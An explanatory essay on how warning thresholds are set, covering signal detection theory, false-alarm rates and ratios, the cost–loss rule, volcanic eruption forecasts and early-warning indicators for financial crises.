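# False alarms and warning thresholds: when to issue a warning and what false alarms cost

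## The four outcomes of a warning decision

A warning is a message that something harmful may be coming, issued early enough for people to act. Weather services warn of tornadoes, volcanologists of eruptions, intelligence analysts of attacks and economists of banking crises, and in recent years some researchers have warned about artificial intelligence. All of them work from incomplete and often ambiguous evidence, so they must decide how strong that evidence has to be before they issue a warning. The required strength is the *threshold*. It can be a measurement, such as the height of a river, or a probability that the event will happen.

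Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but leaves people unwarned before more real disasters. Waiting for more information doesn't easily solve this problem, because it leaves less time for a useful response. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an intelligence analyst who must choose between alerting her superior now and waiting until she knows more.

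Crossing the warner's decision with what then happens gives four outcomes:

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

The psychologist Gary McClelland recommends this table to intelligence agencies but concedes that it is a "rather simplistic" view of the world. A warning can name the right country but the wrong month, and *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes a finer typology for warnings of strategic surprise. Still, the table includes correct silences, which people tend to forget. They are usually by far the most common outcome, but they make no news. McClelland (2011) observes in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* that the public judges American intelligence largely by one miss, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one false alarm, Iraq's supposed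 weapons of mass destruction.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, the standard account of how these outcomes arise, grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft by radar. A radar receiver picks up random noise as well as echoes, and some of the noise looks like an aircraft. According to Fehlner, J. I. Marcum treated the problem statistically in two papers of 1947 and 1948, deriving the probability of detecting an echo from the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Psychologists, notably John Swets, then applied the same reasoning to human judgment, and physicians applied it to diagnosis.

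Pressure inside the eye tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In an illustration from *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), normal eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading above 40 means disease and a reading below 10 means health, but any value from 10 to 40 can come from either kind of eye. A physician who acts on every reading of 30 or more will miss the diseased eyes with lower readings and alarm some healthy patients. No other threshold would avoid both errors, because the two ranges overlap. Warnings of war have the same problem. Troop movements are more common before an attack, but armies also move troops for exercises.

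Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Swets and his co-authors give illustrative figures for mammography. If radiologists call a woman back whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might detect 80% of the cancers present and alarm 20% of the healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might detect 95% of the cancers and alarm 50% of the healthy women. At these rates, the lower threshold would lead to timely detection for 15 more of every 100 women with cancer, but also to worry and further tests for 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

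Only better evidence can reduce both errors together, by pulling the two distributions apart. The term for how well the evidence separates real threats from harmless situations, wherever the threshold lies, is *discrimination*. Its usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which uses two proportions. The *hit rate* is the share of events that a warning preceded. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of quiet periods, those in which no event occurred, that nevertheless brought a warning. The formula is

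d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal, bell-shaped curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The result is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations.

In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people try to tell faces they have studied from new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old; the second scores 98% and 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%. But d′ is 2 for both (1 minus −1, and 2 minus 0), so their memories are equally good. The second person says "yes" on weaker evidence. In the mammography figures, d′ is about 1.7 at the strict threshold and 1.6 at the lenient one, so the radiologists' skill has hardly changed. A warner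 who raises many false alarms may likewise have good judgment and a low threshold, but the false alarms alone aren't enough to tell.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). A strict threshold gives a point near the lower left corner, where both rates are close to zero, and a lenient one gives a point near the upper right. Pure guessing gives the diagonal, on which the two rates are equal. The better the discrimination, the further the curve bows from the diagonal towards the upper left. The area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, is a second measure of discrimination. An assessor with an area of 0.75 who is shown one real threat and one harmless case will pick out the real one 75% of the time. The area is often a safer measure in practice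 than the simple version of d′, because it does not assume two bell curves of equal width.

### False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to issue tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* page, a teaching example from an Australian weather research body, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley claimed an accuracy above 95%, and 96.6% of these forecasts were correct. A critic then pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. When events are rare, the percentage of correct forecasts depends mostly on how rare they are.

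Finley forecast a tornado on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. The same 72 false alarms made up 72% of his 100 tornado forecasts. This second figure is the *false-alarm ratio*, the share of issued warnings that no event followed.

Even specialists confuse the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) wrote that the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 was 0.76, meaning that about one warning in four came true, but this figure is the false-alarm ratio. Their *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrected the term and surveyed 26 articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals that used these expressions, finding that 10 were inconsistent with the accepted definitions. In medicine, the hit rate is called "sensitivity", one minus the false-alarm rate is "specificity", and one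 minus the false-alarm ratio is "positive predictive value".

The two figures also matter to different people. Cazares (2017) writes in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* that developers of military and homeland-security detectors look at the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while operators care about what share of alarms are real. In her imaginary example, an air-cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It sounds an alarm for 90 of those 100 and for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developer is satisfied with the 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, but only 15% of the 590 alarms are real, so the operator may stop listening. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors after somebody aboard had switched off the audible alarm because its beeps bothered him.

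The false-alarm rate is also difficult to use in practice because it depends on counting the occasions when nothing happened. Cargo can be counted item by item, but peace has no natural unit, so an analyst who counts quiet days will get a far lower rate from the same false alarms than one who counts quiet years. Cazares notes that testers often report false alarms per hour or per square kilometre when there are no separate items to count. The false-alarm ratio avoids this problem because it needs only a list of the warnings and what followed them.

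### Why rare events bring many false alarms

The *base rate*, which is how often the event happens in the periods or cases under watch, connects the rate to the ratio. McClelland explains it with a drug test. A company believes that 2% of its employees use drugs. Its test has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3 and is much better than radiologists achieve with mammograms. For 1,000 employees the expected results are:

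| | Drug user | Not a drug user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive test** | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| **Negative test** | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 people who test positive, only 19 use drugs. An employee with a positive result therefore has a 28% chance of being a user, and the false-alarm ratio is 72%. The ratio is this high because the test misclassifies the same small share of users and non-users, and there are 980 non-users but only 20 users.

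With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate, the general relation is

false-alarm ratio = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp]

The same relation is easier to read as odds. The number of hits for each false alarm equals H/F multiplied by p/(1 − p). In the drug test H/F is 19, so a positive result multiplies the odds of drug use by 19. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 49, so a positive result raises them only to 19 to 49, which is still well below even.

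Attacks and disasters are usually much rarer than drug use. If one case in 10,000 were a real threat, a detector as good as McClelland's would raise more than 500 false alarms for every hit. To make even half of its alarms true, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% without losing any hits. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 million false alarms for each real bomb for a plastic-explosives detector that the Federal Aviation Administration once considered for luggage. That detector also had 95% hits and 5% false alarms, which implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags. McClelland concludes that anyone searching for terrorists among airline passengers must expect many false alarms for each correct detection, and he suggests that agencies use the theory to explain this to policymakers in advance.

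A stricter threshold helps, at a price. Suppose a forecaster has a d′ of 2, which is about what Finley's record works out at, and watches 1,000 periods of which 20 end in disaster. With bell curves of equal width, the expected results are:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Disasters missed, of 20 | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | fewer than 1 | 490 | 96% |
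| Midway between the curves | 84% | 16% | 3 | 156 | 90% |
| Strict | 50% | 2.3% | 10 | 22 | 69% |
| Very strict | 16% | 0.1% | 17 | 1 | 29% |

This forecaster can bring the false-alarm ratio below one half only by missing most of the disasters. If better evidence raises d′ to 3 and the threshold stays midway between the curves, misses fall from about 3 to about 1 and false alarms from 156 to about 65, but 78% of the warnings are still false. A high false-alarm ratio alone is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is careless or the method is bad.

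One way to get better evidence is to test twice. Cazares sends the 590 items that set off her imaginary cargo scanner to a second, more expensive machine. It sounds an alarm for 88 of the 90 real threats and only 20 of the 500 harmless items, so 81% of the final alarms are real. The second machine does well partly because the first has raised the base rate of threats among the items it scans from 1% to 15%. But the second scan misses two more threats and takes time, and a delay is easier to accept for cargo than for a town waiting for a volcano warning.

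How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. At an airport, a false alarm means a searched suitcase and an annoyed passenger. In security screening by polygraph, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), officials might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching one spy, or else pay for long investigations of everyone who failed the test. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains that a baggage screener has reason to demand strong evidence because bombs are so rare, but also reason to act on weak evidence because missing one would be so terrible. He adds that people seem poorly equipped to find the best threshold when events are very rare. Swets and colleagues give a formula that combines the base rate with the costs and benefits of the outcomes, but the user has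 to supply those costs, and Scurich (2022), writing on aviation security, calls the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment".

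## Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors

The cost–loss rule turns the costs of the two errors into a threshold. It comes from meteorology, and the reasoning is short. Suppose that a protective action, such as evacuating a village, costs C, and that a disaster for which nobody has prepared costs L. Assume for now that the action prevents the whole loss. If the probability of a disaster is q, acting costs C whether or not the disaster comes, while doing nothing costs L with probability q, or qL on average. Acting is cheaper on average whenever qL exceeds C, so the rule is to act when

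q > C/L

The fraction C/L is the *cost–loss ratio*. If an evacuation costs 2 million dollars and would avert a loss of 100 million, the ratio is 2%. The authorities should order the evacuation once the probability of disaster rises above 2%, even though the disaster will probably not happen.

A warner often has evidence, such as a swarm of small earthquakes, with no probability attached. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common that evidence is before a disaster than in a quiet period. It multiplies the odds given by the base rate p, just as a positive drug test multiplied the odds of drug use by 19. A probability of C/L is the same as odds of C to L − C, so the rule becomes: act when

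likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × C/(L − C)

The first factor grows as the disaster becomes rarer, and the second grows as the action becomes more expensive relative to the loss. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives a more general version for cases in which all four outcomes have their own costs. It replaces C/(L − C) with the difference in cost between a false alarm and a correct silence, divided by the difference in cost between a miss and a hit.

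Their tuberculosis example shows how much the best threshold depends on the base rate. They take an American estimate from 1971 that a false alarm is 1/400 as costly as a miss, and apply it to a test with a d′ of 1. In the United States, where they put the base rate at 0.05%, the required likelihood ratio is 5. The best threshold there gives false alarms for 1.6% of healthy people and detects 14% of cases. In Lusaka province, Zambia, where the base rate was 0.87%, the required ratio is 0.28, and the best threshold gives false alarms for 78% of healthy people and detects 96% of cases. The probability at which a doctor should act is about 0.25% in both places, but an American patient needs much stronger test evidence to reach it.

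### A worked example

If a disaster has a base rate of 1%, action costs 2 and the loss is 100, the required likelihood ratio is 99 × 2/98, or about 2.0. The forecaster might have a d′ of 1.5, the value that *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) lists for rain forecasts in Chicago.

To find the hit rate, put the centre of the bell curve for quiet periods at 0 and the centre of the curve for periods before a disaster at 1.5. The likelihood ratio at a point x on this scale is e^(1.5x − 1.125), which reaches 2.0 at x = 1.22. About 61% of the disaster curve and 11% of the quiet curve lie above that point, and these are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Over 10,000 periods, of which 100 end in disaster, the results for this threshold and some others are:

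| Threshold | Hits, of 100 | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | 100 | 9,900 | 99% | 20,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of 1 | 77 | 2,244 | 97% | 6,908 |
| **Likelihood ratio of 2.0 (the rule)** | 61 | 1,103 | 95% | 6,222 |
| Likelihood ratio of 6.5 | 31 | 225 | 88% | 7,427 |
| Likelihood ratio of 63 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 9,787 |
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | – | 10,000 |

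The threshold with the lowest total cost produces about 18 false alarms for each hit, a false-alarm ratio of 95%. Anyone who judged the warnings by that ratio would probably call them worthless, but requiring at least half of them to come true would raise the total cost almost to that of never warning.

Kaivanto and Steel also use the formula in reverse to find the costs that would justify a threshold already in use. In the example, requiring half of the warnings to come true would make sense only if the disaster cost about 2.6 times as much as the protective action, but it costs 50 times as much. People who set such a target are implicitly assigning a low cost to a miss, even if they have never thought about it.

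The probability of disaster is 2% at the threshold but higher when the evidence is stronger, so about 5% of all warnings come true. In general, if a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and every warning has a probability above C/L, the share of warnings that come true will exceed C/L in the long run. The false-alarm ratio should therefore stay below 1 − C/L, which is 98% here. A higher ratio over a long record would suggest that the threshold is too low or the probabilities are too high.

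### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied the same reasoning to the body's defences. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that may come from a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories and an attack would cost 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms and that this is normal. That figure is an upper limit, because it applies only to noises that just reach the threshold, but most flights will still be unnecessary.

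The name comes from household smoke detectors, which sometimes go off when somebody burns toast. Johnson (2013) explains that manufacturers make them this sensitive deliberately, because the device cannot always distinguish between particles from toast and particles from a house fire, and missing a fire is far worse than a false alarm.

The principle justifies a sensitive alarm only when responding does little harm, a miss does a lot, and the evidence leaves real doubt about the danger. If fleeing used 5,000 calories, the animal should flee only when the chance of a lion was at least 50%, and a lion would be there more than half the times it fled. A smoke detector that flooded the house would likewise need a much higher threshold than one that beeps. Nesse's simple formula also assumes that the response gives complete protection.

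### Eruption forecasts at five volcanoes

Volcanoes are a natural place to test the rule, since closing a hiking trail is cheap and an eruption can kill everyone on it. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied it to Whakaari and Ruapehu in New Zealand, Ontake in Japan, Copahue on the border of Chile and Argentina, and Bezymianny in Russia. Their machine-learning model reads four days of seismic data and produces a number between 0 and 1 every ten minutes, with higher numbers meaning that an eruption within 48 hours is more likely. They ran it on past records that they had kept out of its training, tried each possible threshold, and counted the false alarms and missed eruptions. For a record with one eruption, their measure of a forecast's value is

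value = 1 − (C × false alarms + L × miss rate)/L

A value of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no gain over never acting. The threshold with the highest value is almost the same as the one the cost–loss rule gives, differing only because this formula leaves out the cost of acting before a real eruption.

At Whakaari, where an eruption in December 2019 killed 22 people, Ardid and colleagues assumed that each false alarm costs 0.5 million US dollars and that 20% of missed eruptions cause a loss of 20 million. The average loss per miss is then 4 million, and the cost–loss ratio is 12.5%. The best threshold was 0.89, and it stayed between about 0.85 and 0.90 when they varied the costs. If the model's output were a probability, this threshold would mean closing the island only when an eruption was almost certain, but under the cost–loss rule the island should close once the probability passes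 12.5%.

The model's output is the share of its decision trees (up to 200) that classify the recent data as pre-eruptive. This share is not a probability, although Ardid and colleagues at one point describe the threshold as one. An earlier paper on the method, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, calls the output a "non-probability value". The researchers had about 164 stretches of data from before eruptions and more than 50,000 from quiet times. They discarded quiet stretches at random until the numbers were equal, so half of the stretches used to train the trees came before an eruption. Outputs from a model trained this way will be much higher than the real chance of an eruption.

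An older version of the model, built for Whakaari alone, gives an estimate of how much higher the threshold should be. *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) found that a threshold of 0.8 produced 58 alerts in nine years, five of which contained eruptions, so an alert meant about a 9% chance of an eruption. At 0.93 there were 26 alerts, and the chance was 15%. A threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 would therefore correspond to a probability of roughly 10%, close to the cost–loss ratio of 12.5%.

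The 2026 results also fit this explanation. At Whakaari, the best threshold was 0.89 for a model trained on that volcano's own eruptions but 0.62 for one trained on other volcanoes. If both models had produced accurate probabilities, the same costs would have led to the same threshold. Before setting its threshold at C/L, an agency that adopts such a model must work out from past records how often an eruption followed each level of output.

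The close match with 12.5% may be partly luck, because the cost figures in the 2026 study are inconsistent. Ardid and colleagues treat 20 million dollars in one place as the loss in the worst fifth of misses, and in another as the average across all misses. The second reading would make the cost–loss ratio 2.5%. They also report that the best threshold at Whakaari would have saved about 220 million dollars, or 55% of the avoidable loss. That puts the avoidable loss near 400 million, but five missed eruptions at 20 million each come to only 100 million. If the five eruptions did account for 400 million, the loss would be 80 million each and the ratio about 0.6%.

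The 2014 eruption of Ontake killed 63 people. Ardid and colleagues calculate that forecasts could have cut the losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. They assume that closing the trails costs $1 million a day and that the missed eruption cost $400 million, so 40 false alarms would cost $40 million, a tenth of the loss.

But this figure depends on the period chosen. The record covers only 2013 and 2014 and includes the one eruption, which makes the base rate look far higher than it would over several decades. If false alarms continued at about 20 a year, their cost would equal the loss from one such eruption after roughly 20 years. The forecasts would save more than they cost only if deadly eruptions came more often than that. There is some reason to expect many false alarms, because in the 2025 paper the model's output at Ontake stayed high through long quiet periods. Ardid and colleagues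 call Ontake a stress test and note that the model gave far fewer false signals at Mount St. Helens.

They also admit that nobody can know the best threshold in advance. For agencies starting out, they recommend 0.65 to 0.70, which kept the value positive over a wide range of assumed costs. At Whakaari, a threshold of 0.60 would still have saved 36%. They also mention that the 1976 evacuation at La Soufrière in Guadeloupe was later judged justified although no eruption followed, but they mistakenly place it in Saint Vincent, which has a volcano of the same name.

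### Partial protection and uncertain costs

L should be only the part of the loss that the action would prevent, because few warnings prevent all of it. An evacuation saves people but not their houses, and some people will stay behind. If the action in the worked example prevented only half of the loss of 100, the threshold would rise from 2% to 4% and the required likelihood ratio from 2.0 to 4.1. The hit rate would fall from 61% to 42%, and there would be about 11 false alarms for each hit.

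Kaivanto and Steel's figures for lead poisoning, from a 1991 study, show how large this correction can be. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case cost $4,361, so detection saved only $1,798. Counting the full $6,159 as avoidable would make a miss look more than three times as bad as it was. When no effective treatment exists, very little is lost by missing a disease, however terrible it is. The same must be true of failing to warn people about a disaster they can't escape.

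Costs are also hard to estimate. Ardid and colleagues note that official values for one human life range from 2.7 million US dollars in New Zealand to 12.5 million in the United States. The result can also depend on whether costs are counted per alert or per day. The 58 alerts in Dempsey and colleagues' test covered 8.5% of nine years, or about 280 days. They would have cost 29 million at 0.5 million per alert, but 140 million at 0.5 million per day. If each of the five eruptions that the alerts anticipated would have caused a loss of 20 million, the alerts would have averted 100 million in losses, which is more than they cost per alert but less than they cost per day.

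A small error in estimating the loss adds much less to the total cost than a large one. If the loss in the worked example is really 200, but the forecaster uses the threshold for 100, the total cost is about 10% higher than it need be. If the loss is really 1,000, the same threshold leads to a cost of about 41,000, compared with 16,000 for the best threshold and 20,000 for warning every time. A forecaster who knows the costs to within a factor of two can therefore use the rule with some confidence. One who knows them only to within a factor of ten should compare several thresholds and avoid any that would be very costly if the loss turned out to be at the high end.

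### Repeated decisions and the option to wait

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so its benefit may take a long time to appear. At Whakaari, Ardid and colleagues found that the cost of false alarms could for a while exceed the cost of doing nothing, because many eruptions harm nobody. They conclude that accepting many false alarms is rational only over a long enough period. An official who faces one volcanic crisis in a career may see the cost of false alarms but not the benefit. The rule still gives the lowest expected cost for a single decision, but the outcome of that decision can't show whether the threshold was right.

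A different problem arises when each response uses up something the next one will need. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that loses one unit of energy in every time step and gains two by foraging. It dies if it forages when a predator is present or if its energy runs out, and it must reach a certain energy level to breed. In this model, the animal should flee less readily as the chance of danger rises from 5% to 20%, contrary to the standard advice to flee more readily when predators are common. An animal that kept hiding would starve, and hiding only postpones the risk, because the next period will be just as dangerous. If the danger is likely to pass soon, however, the standard advice applies, and the animal should wait it out.

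Similarly, a fishing village can stay ashore for a storm but not for a whole season of doubtful weather. Repeated false alarms may also make people less likely to follow later warnings, an effect the simple rule leaves out.

The rule also treats the choice as now or never, although a warner can often wait for better evidence. Suppose that the probability of disaster is 4%, with the costs from the worked example. Acting now costs 2 and never acting costs 4 on average, so under the rule the warner should act. Suppose also that evidence arriving tomorrow will settle whether the disaster is coming. Let h be the chance that a coming disaster strikes before that evidence arrives. Waiting then costs 0.04 × (100h + 2(1 − h)) on average, which is less than 2 as long as h is below about one half. If h is one quarter, waiting costs about 1.1. The threshold for acting immediately should therefore be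 higher than C/L when good evidence will arrive soon and the disaster is unlikely to strike first.

That condition often fails. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts Nesse's example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. The impala could investigate before it runs, but the delay might be fatal. Dempsey and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 on their model's output would have given 17 hours' warning of the 2019 eruption at Whakaari. Waiting until the output peaked at 0.94 would have left only four hours to clear the island.

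### Who bears each cost

The cost C and the loss L usually fall on different people. When Whakaari is closed, tour operators lose revenue and visitors lose a trip. When a warning is missed, visitors and guides may die, and public agencies pay for the rescue and its legal aftermath. Suppose an operator bears the whole cost of a closure, 0.5 million dollars, but only a quarter of the average loss of 4 million. Its cost–loss ratio is then 50%, four times the ratio for society as a whole. For a visitor the ratio is tiny. Of the 47 people on the island in 2019, 21 died by Dempsey and colleagues' count. At New Zealand's official value of a life, a tourist should give up a $200 trip if the chance of an eruption during the visit exceeds about one in 6,000.

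The cost–loss rule can add these costs, but the total doesn't show the disagreement. Ardid and colleagues suggest reporting the private costs and the public gains separately, and warn that tour operators may lobby against precautionary closures. Dempsey and colleagues call the question of who should set the threshold "a societal debate".

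## Choosing thresholds from past data: financial crises

To apply the cost–loss rule, forecasters must know how much more common the evidence is before a disaster than in quiet periods. Economists can estimate this for financial crises by counting past cases, because many countries have published monthly figures on trade, money and exchange rates since about 1970, and some have had several crises in that time. Economists have used these records to develop a method for setting thresholds, but many of the thresholds that fitted past data did badly on the next crisis.

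### The signals approach

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart introduced the *signals approach* in *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1998). In a currency crisis, investors rush to sell a country's currency, and either its value collapses or the central bank spends much of its foreign reserves to support it. The method has five steps:

1. Define a crisis. For each country and month, the three economists combined the percentage fall in the currency and the percentage fall in reserves into one index. A crisis begins when the index is more than three standard deviations above its average.
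2. Choose indicators. They picked 15 monthly series, including exports, reserves, bank deposits, output and share prices. Most enter as the change over the past year.
3. Set a warning window. Theirs was 24 months, so a signal is a hit if a crisis follows within two years and a false alarm if none does.
4. Try a threshold. This is a percentile of each country's own history, such as the most extreme 10% of months. The percentile is the same everywhere, but the value behind it is not. In a later version of the system, the worst 10% of months meant a yearly fall in reserves of more than 9% in Thailand and nearly 50% in Mexico.
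5. Count the four outcomes month by month, repeat for other percentiles, and keep the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

The *noise-to-signal ratio* is an indicator's false-alarm rate divided by its hit rate. A signal multiplies the odds of a crisis by the inverse of this ratio, so a signal with a ratio of 1 carries no information.

The later version comes from a Federal Reserve economist. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, reran the original study on the same 20 countries. These are some of the results:

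| Indicator | Ratio, original | Ratio, rerun | Crises with at least one signal, original | Crises with at least one signal, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (currency overvalued against its trend) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 57% | 44% |
| Exports | 0.42 | 0.52 | 85% | 77% |
| Share prices | 0.47 | 0.57 | 64% | 62% |
| Broad money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 0.54 | 80% | 63% |
| Output | 0.52 | 0.57 | 77% | 61% |
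| Imports | 1.16 | 1.2 | 54% | 48% |
| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | 1.69 | 2.3 | 67% | 28% |

An overvalued currency was the best indicator in both studies. In the original, a crisis followed 67% of its signals within two years, so only a third were false alarms. That share is low largely because the base rate was high. Edison's figures imply that about a quarter of all months in the sample fell within two years of a crisis, because the window is long and such studies usually include only countries that have had a crisis. An economist watching a country with no such history should expect far more false alarms.

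The table also shows that an indicator can have an excellent ratio and still give no signal before most crises. In the rerun, the exchange rate gave many signals before some crises but none before 56% of them.

### Why the lowest ratio is a poor guide

Suppose that a record covers 1,000 months, 100 of them before crises, and that an economist is choosing between two thresholds for the same indicator:

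| Threshold | Hits, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 30 | 0.17 |
| Loose | 60 | 180 | 0.33 |

Someone using the signals approach would choose the strict threshold because its ratio is lower, although it misses 80% of the pre-crisis months. The indicator's discrimination is about the same at both thresholds (d′ is 1.0 at the strict one and 1.1 at the loose one), so the lower ratio comes from warning less often. With two bell curves of equal width, the ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises, so no threshold minimizes it short of never warning.

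In practice, researchers avoid that result by limiting the search. Edison tried only thresholds between the most extreme 10% and the most extreme 20% of months. For nine of her 14 indicators, the ratio was lowest at 10%, the strictest value she allowed, so the limit of the search set the threshold. Edison also gives the example of a country with 300 months of data and four crises. The warning windows contain 96 months, but an indicator with a 10% threshold can signal in at most 30 months, so even a perfect indicator would miss more than two-thirds of the months in those windows.

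*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) tested the thresholds on the Asian crisis of 1997. It estimated them from data up to April 1995, as an economist could have done just before the crisis, and combined the indicators into a probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with lower noise-to-signal ratios. It then applied the system to the period from May 1995 to December 1997, which had 460 monthly observations, 122 of them before a crisis. An alarm at probabilities above 50% would have sounded six times, with five hits and one false alarm. An alarm at 25% would have sounded 83 times, with 31 hits and 52 false alarms. The noise-to-signal ratio is much lower for the 50% alarm (0.07) than for the 25% alarm (0.61), even though the 50% alarm misses 96% of the pre-crisis months.

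### Weighting the two errors

The repair is to state how bad each error is. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2000), in *Monitoring Banking Sector Fragility*, proposed a warning system for banking crises that officials can adjust to their own preferences between misses and false alarms. It rests on a logit model, a regression that turns several indicators into one probability. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used a simple *loss function* that also works for single indicators:

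loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and θ is the weight on misses, between 0 and 1. For the two thresholds above, and for two policies that need no data, the losses are:

| Policy | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Strict threshold | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Loose threshold | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
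| Always warn | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the loose threshold is best. With a weight of 0.2 on misses, the strict one is best, but it barely improves on never warning. With a weight of 0.8, the best policy is to warn all the time. Alessi and Detken therefore measure an indicator's *usefulness* by how far it reduces the loss below that of always warning or never warning, whichever is lower. This is a harder test than requiring a noise-to-signal ratio below 1. In the Asian test, the 25% alarm has a loss of 0.45 at equal weights, so its usefulness is only 0.05.

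Equal weights on the two error rates make one missed month count nine times as much as one month of false alarm, because the example has 100 pre-crisis months and 900 quiet ones. *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* (Sarlin, 2013) builds the base rate into the formula, so that the weight applies to each single error. If a missed month and a month of false alarm were equally bad, the economist could count the errors. There are 220 with the loose threshold, 110 with the strict one and 100 with no warnings at all, so never warning would be best. Under the cost–loss rule, equal weights on the rates are right only when the cost–loss ratio equals the base rate, which is 10% here.

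Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that Sarlin's version is hard to use for policy because small changes in the weight can change the result. The example supports this. On Sarlin's scale, never warning is best up to a weight of 0.60 on misses, the strict threshold up to 0.79 and the loose one up to 0.95. If the base rate were 1% instead of 10%, all three switches would fall between 0.94 and 1, and few officials could say whether their weight is 0.95 or 0.98. But the difficulty comes from expressing preferences as a weight between 0 and 1. An official could give the same information by saying that a missed month is about 20 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easier to discuss. Sarlin's point about the base rate still holds.

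When there is no agreement on how to weigh missed crises against false alarms, researchers often compare indicators by the area under the ROC curve. Joining the two points in the example to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of about 0.71. The area helps in choosing an indicator, but it does not give a threshold. It also includes parts of the curve that no government would use, such as those with false-alarm rates above one half, so the indicator with the larger area is not always better at the thresholds a government might choose.

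### The credit-to-GDP gap

Alessi and Detken tested how well 89 indicators could warn, up to six quarters ahead, of costly booms in property and share prices in 18 rich countries. They counted a boom as costly if growth over the next three years fell a total of at least three percentage points short of potential. Their evaluation period, 1979 to 2002, contained 24 costly booms.

When misses and false alarms had equal weight, the best indicator was a worldwide average of the *credit-to-GDP gap*, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and its long-run trend. If households and firms owe 160% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The idea is that lending that grows much faster than the economy for several years probably includes many loans that borrowers can't repay. The worldwide gap gave a signal in 82% of the quarters before a costly boom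 and in 32% of the other quarters. Its loss was 0.25, half the loss from ignoring it. With a weight of 0.2 or 0.8 on misses, however, no indicator reduced the loss by more than 0.07.

Alessi and Detken thought that most central bankers had a weight below 0.5, meaning they minded false alarms more than missed booms. A central bank that misses a boom can soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, but one that stops a harmless boom will face angry criticism. Even if the boom was dangerous, the bank may get no credit for stopping it, since nobody sees the crash it prevented.

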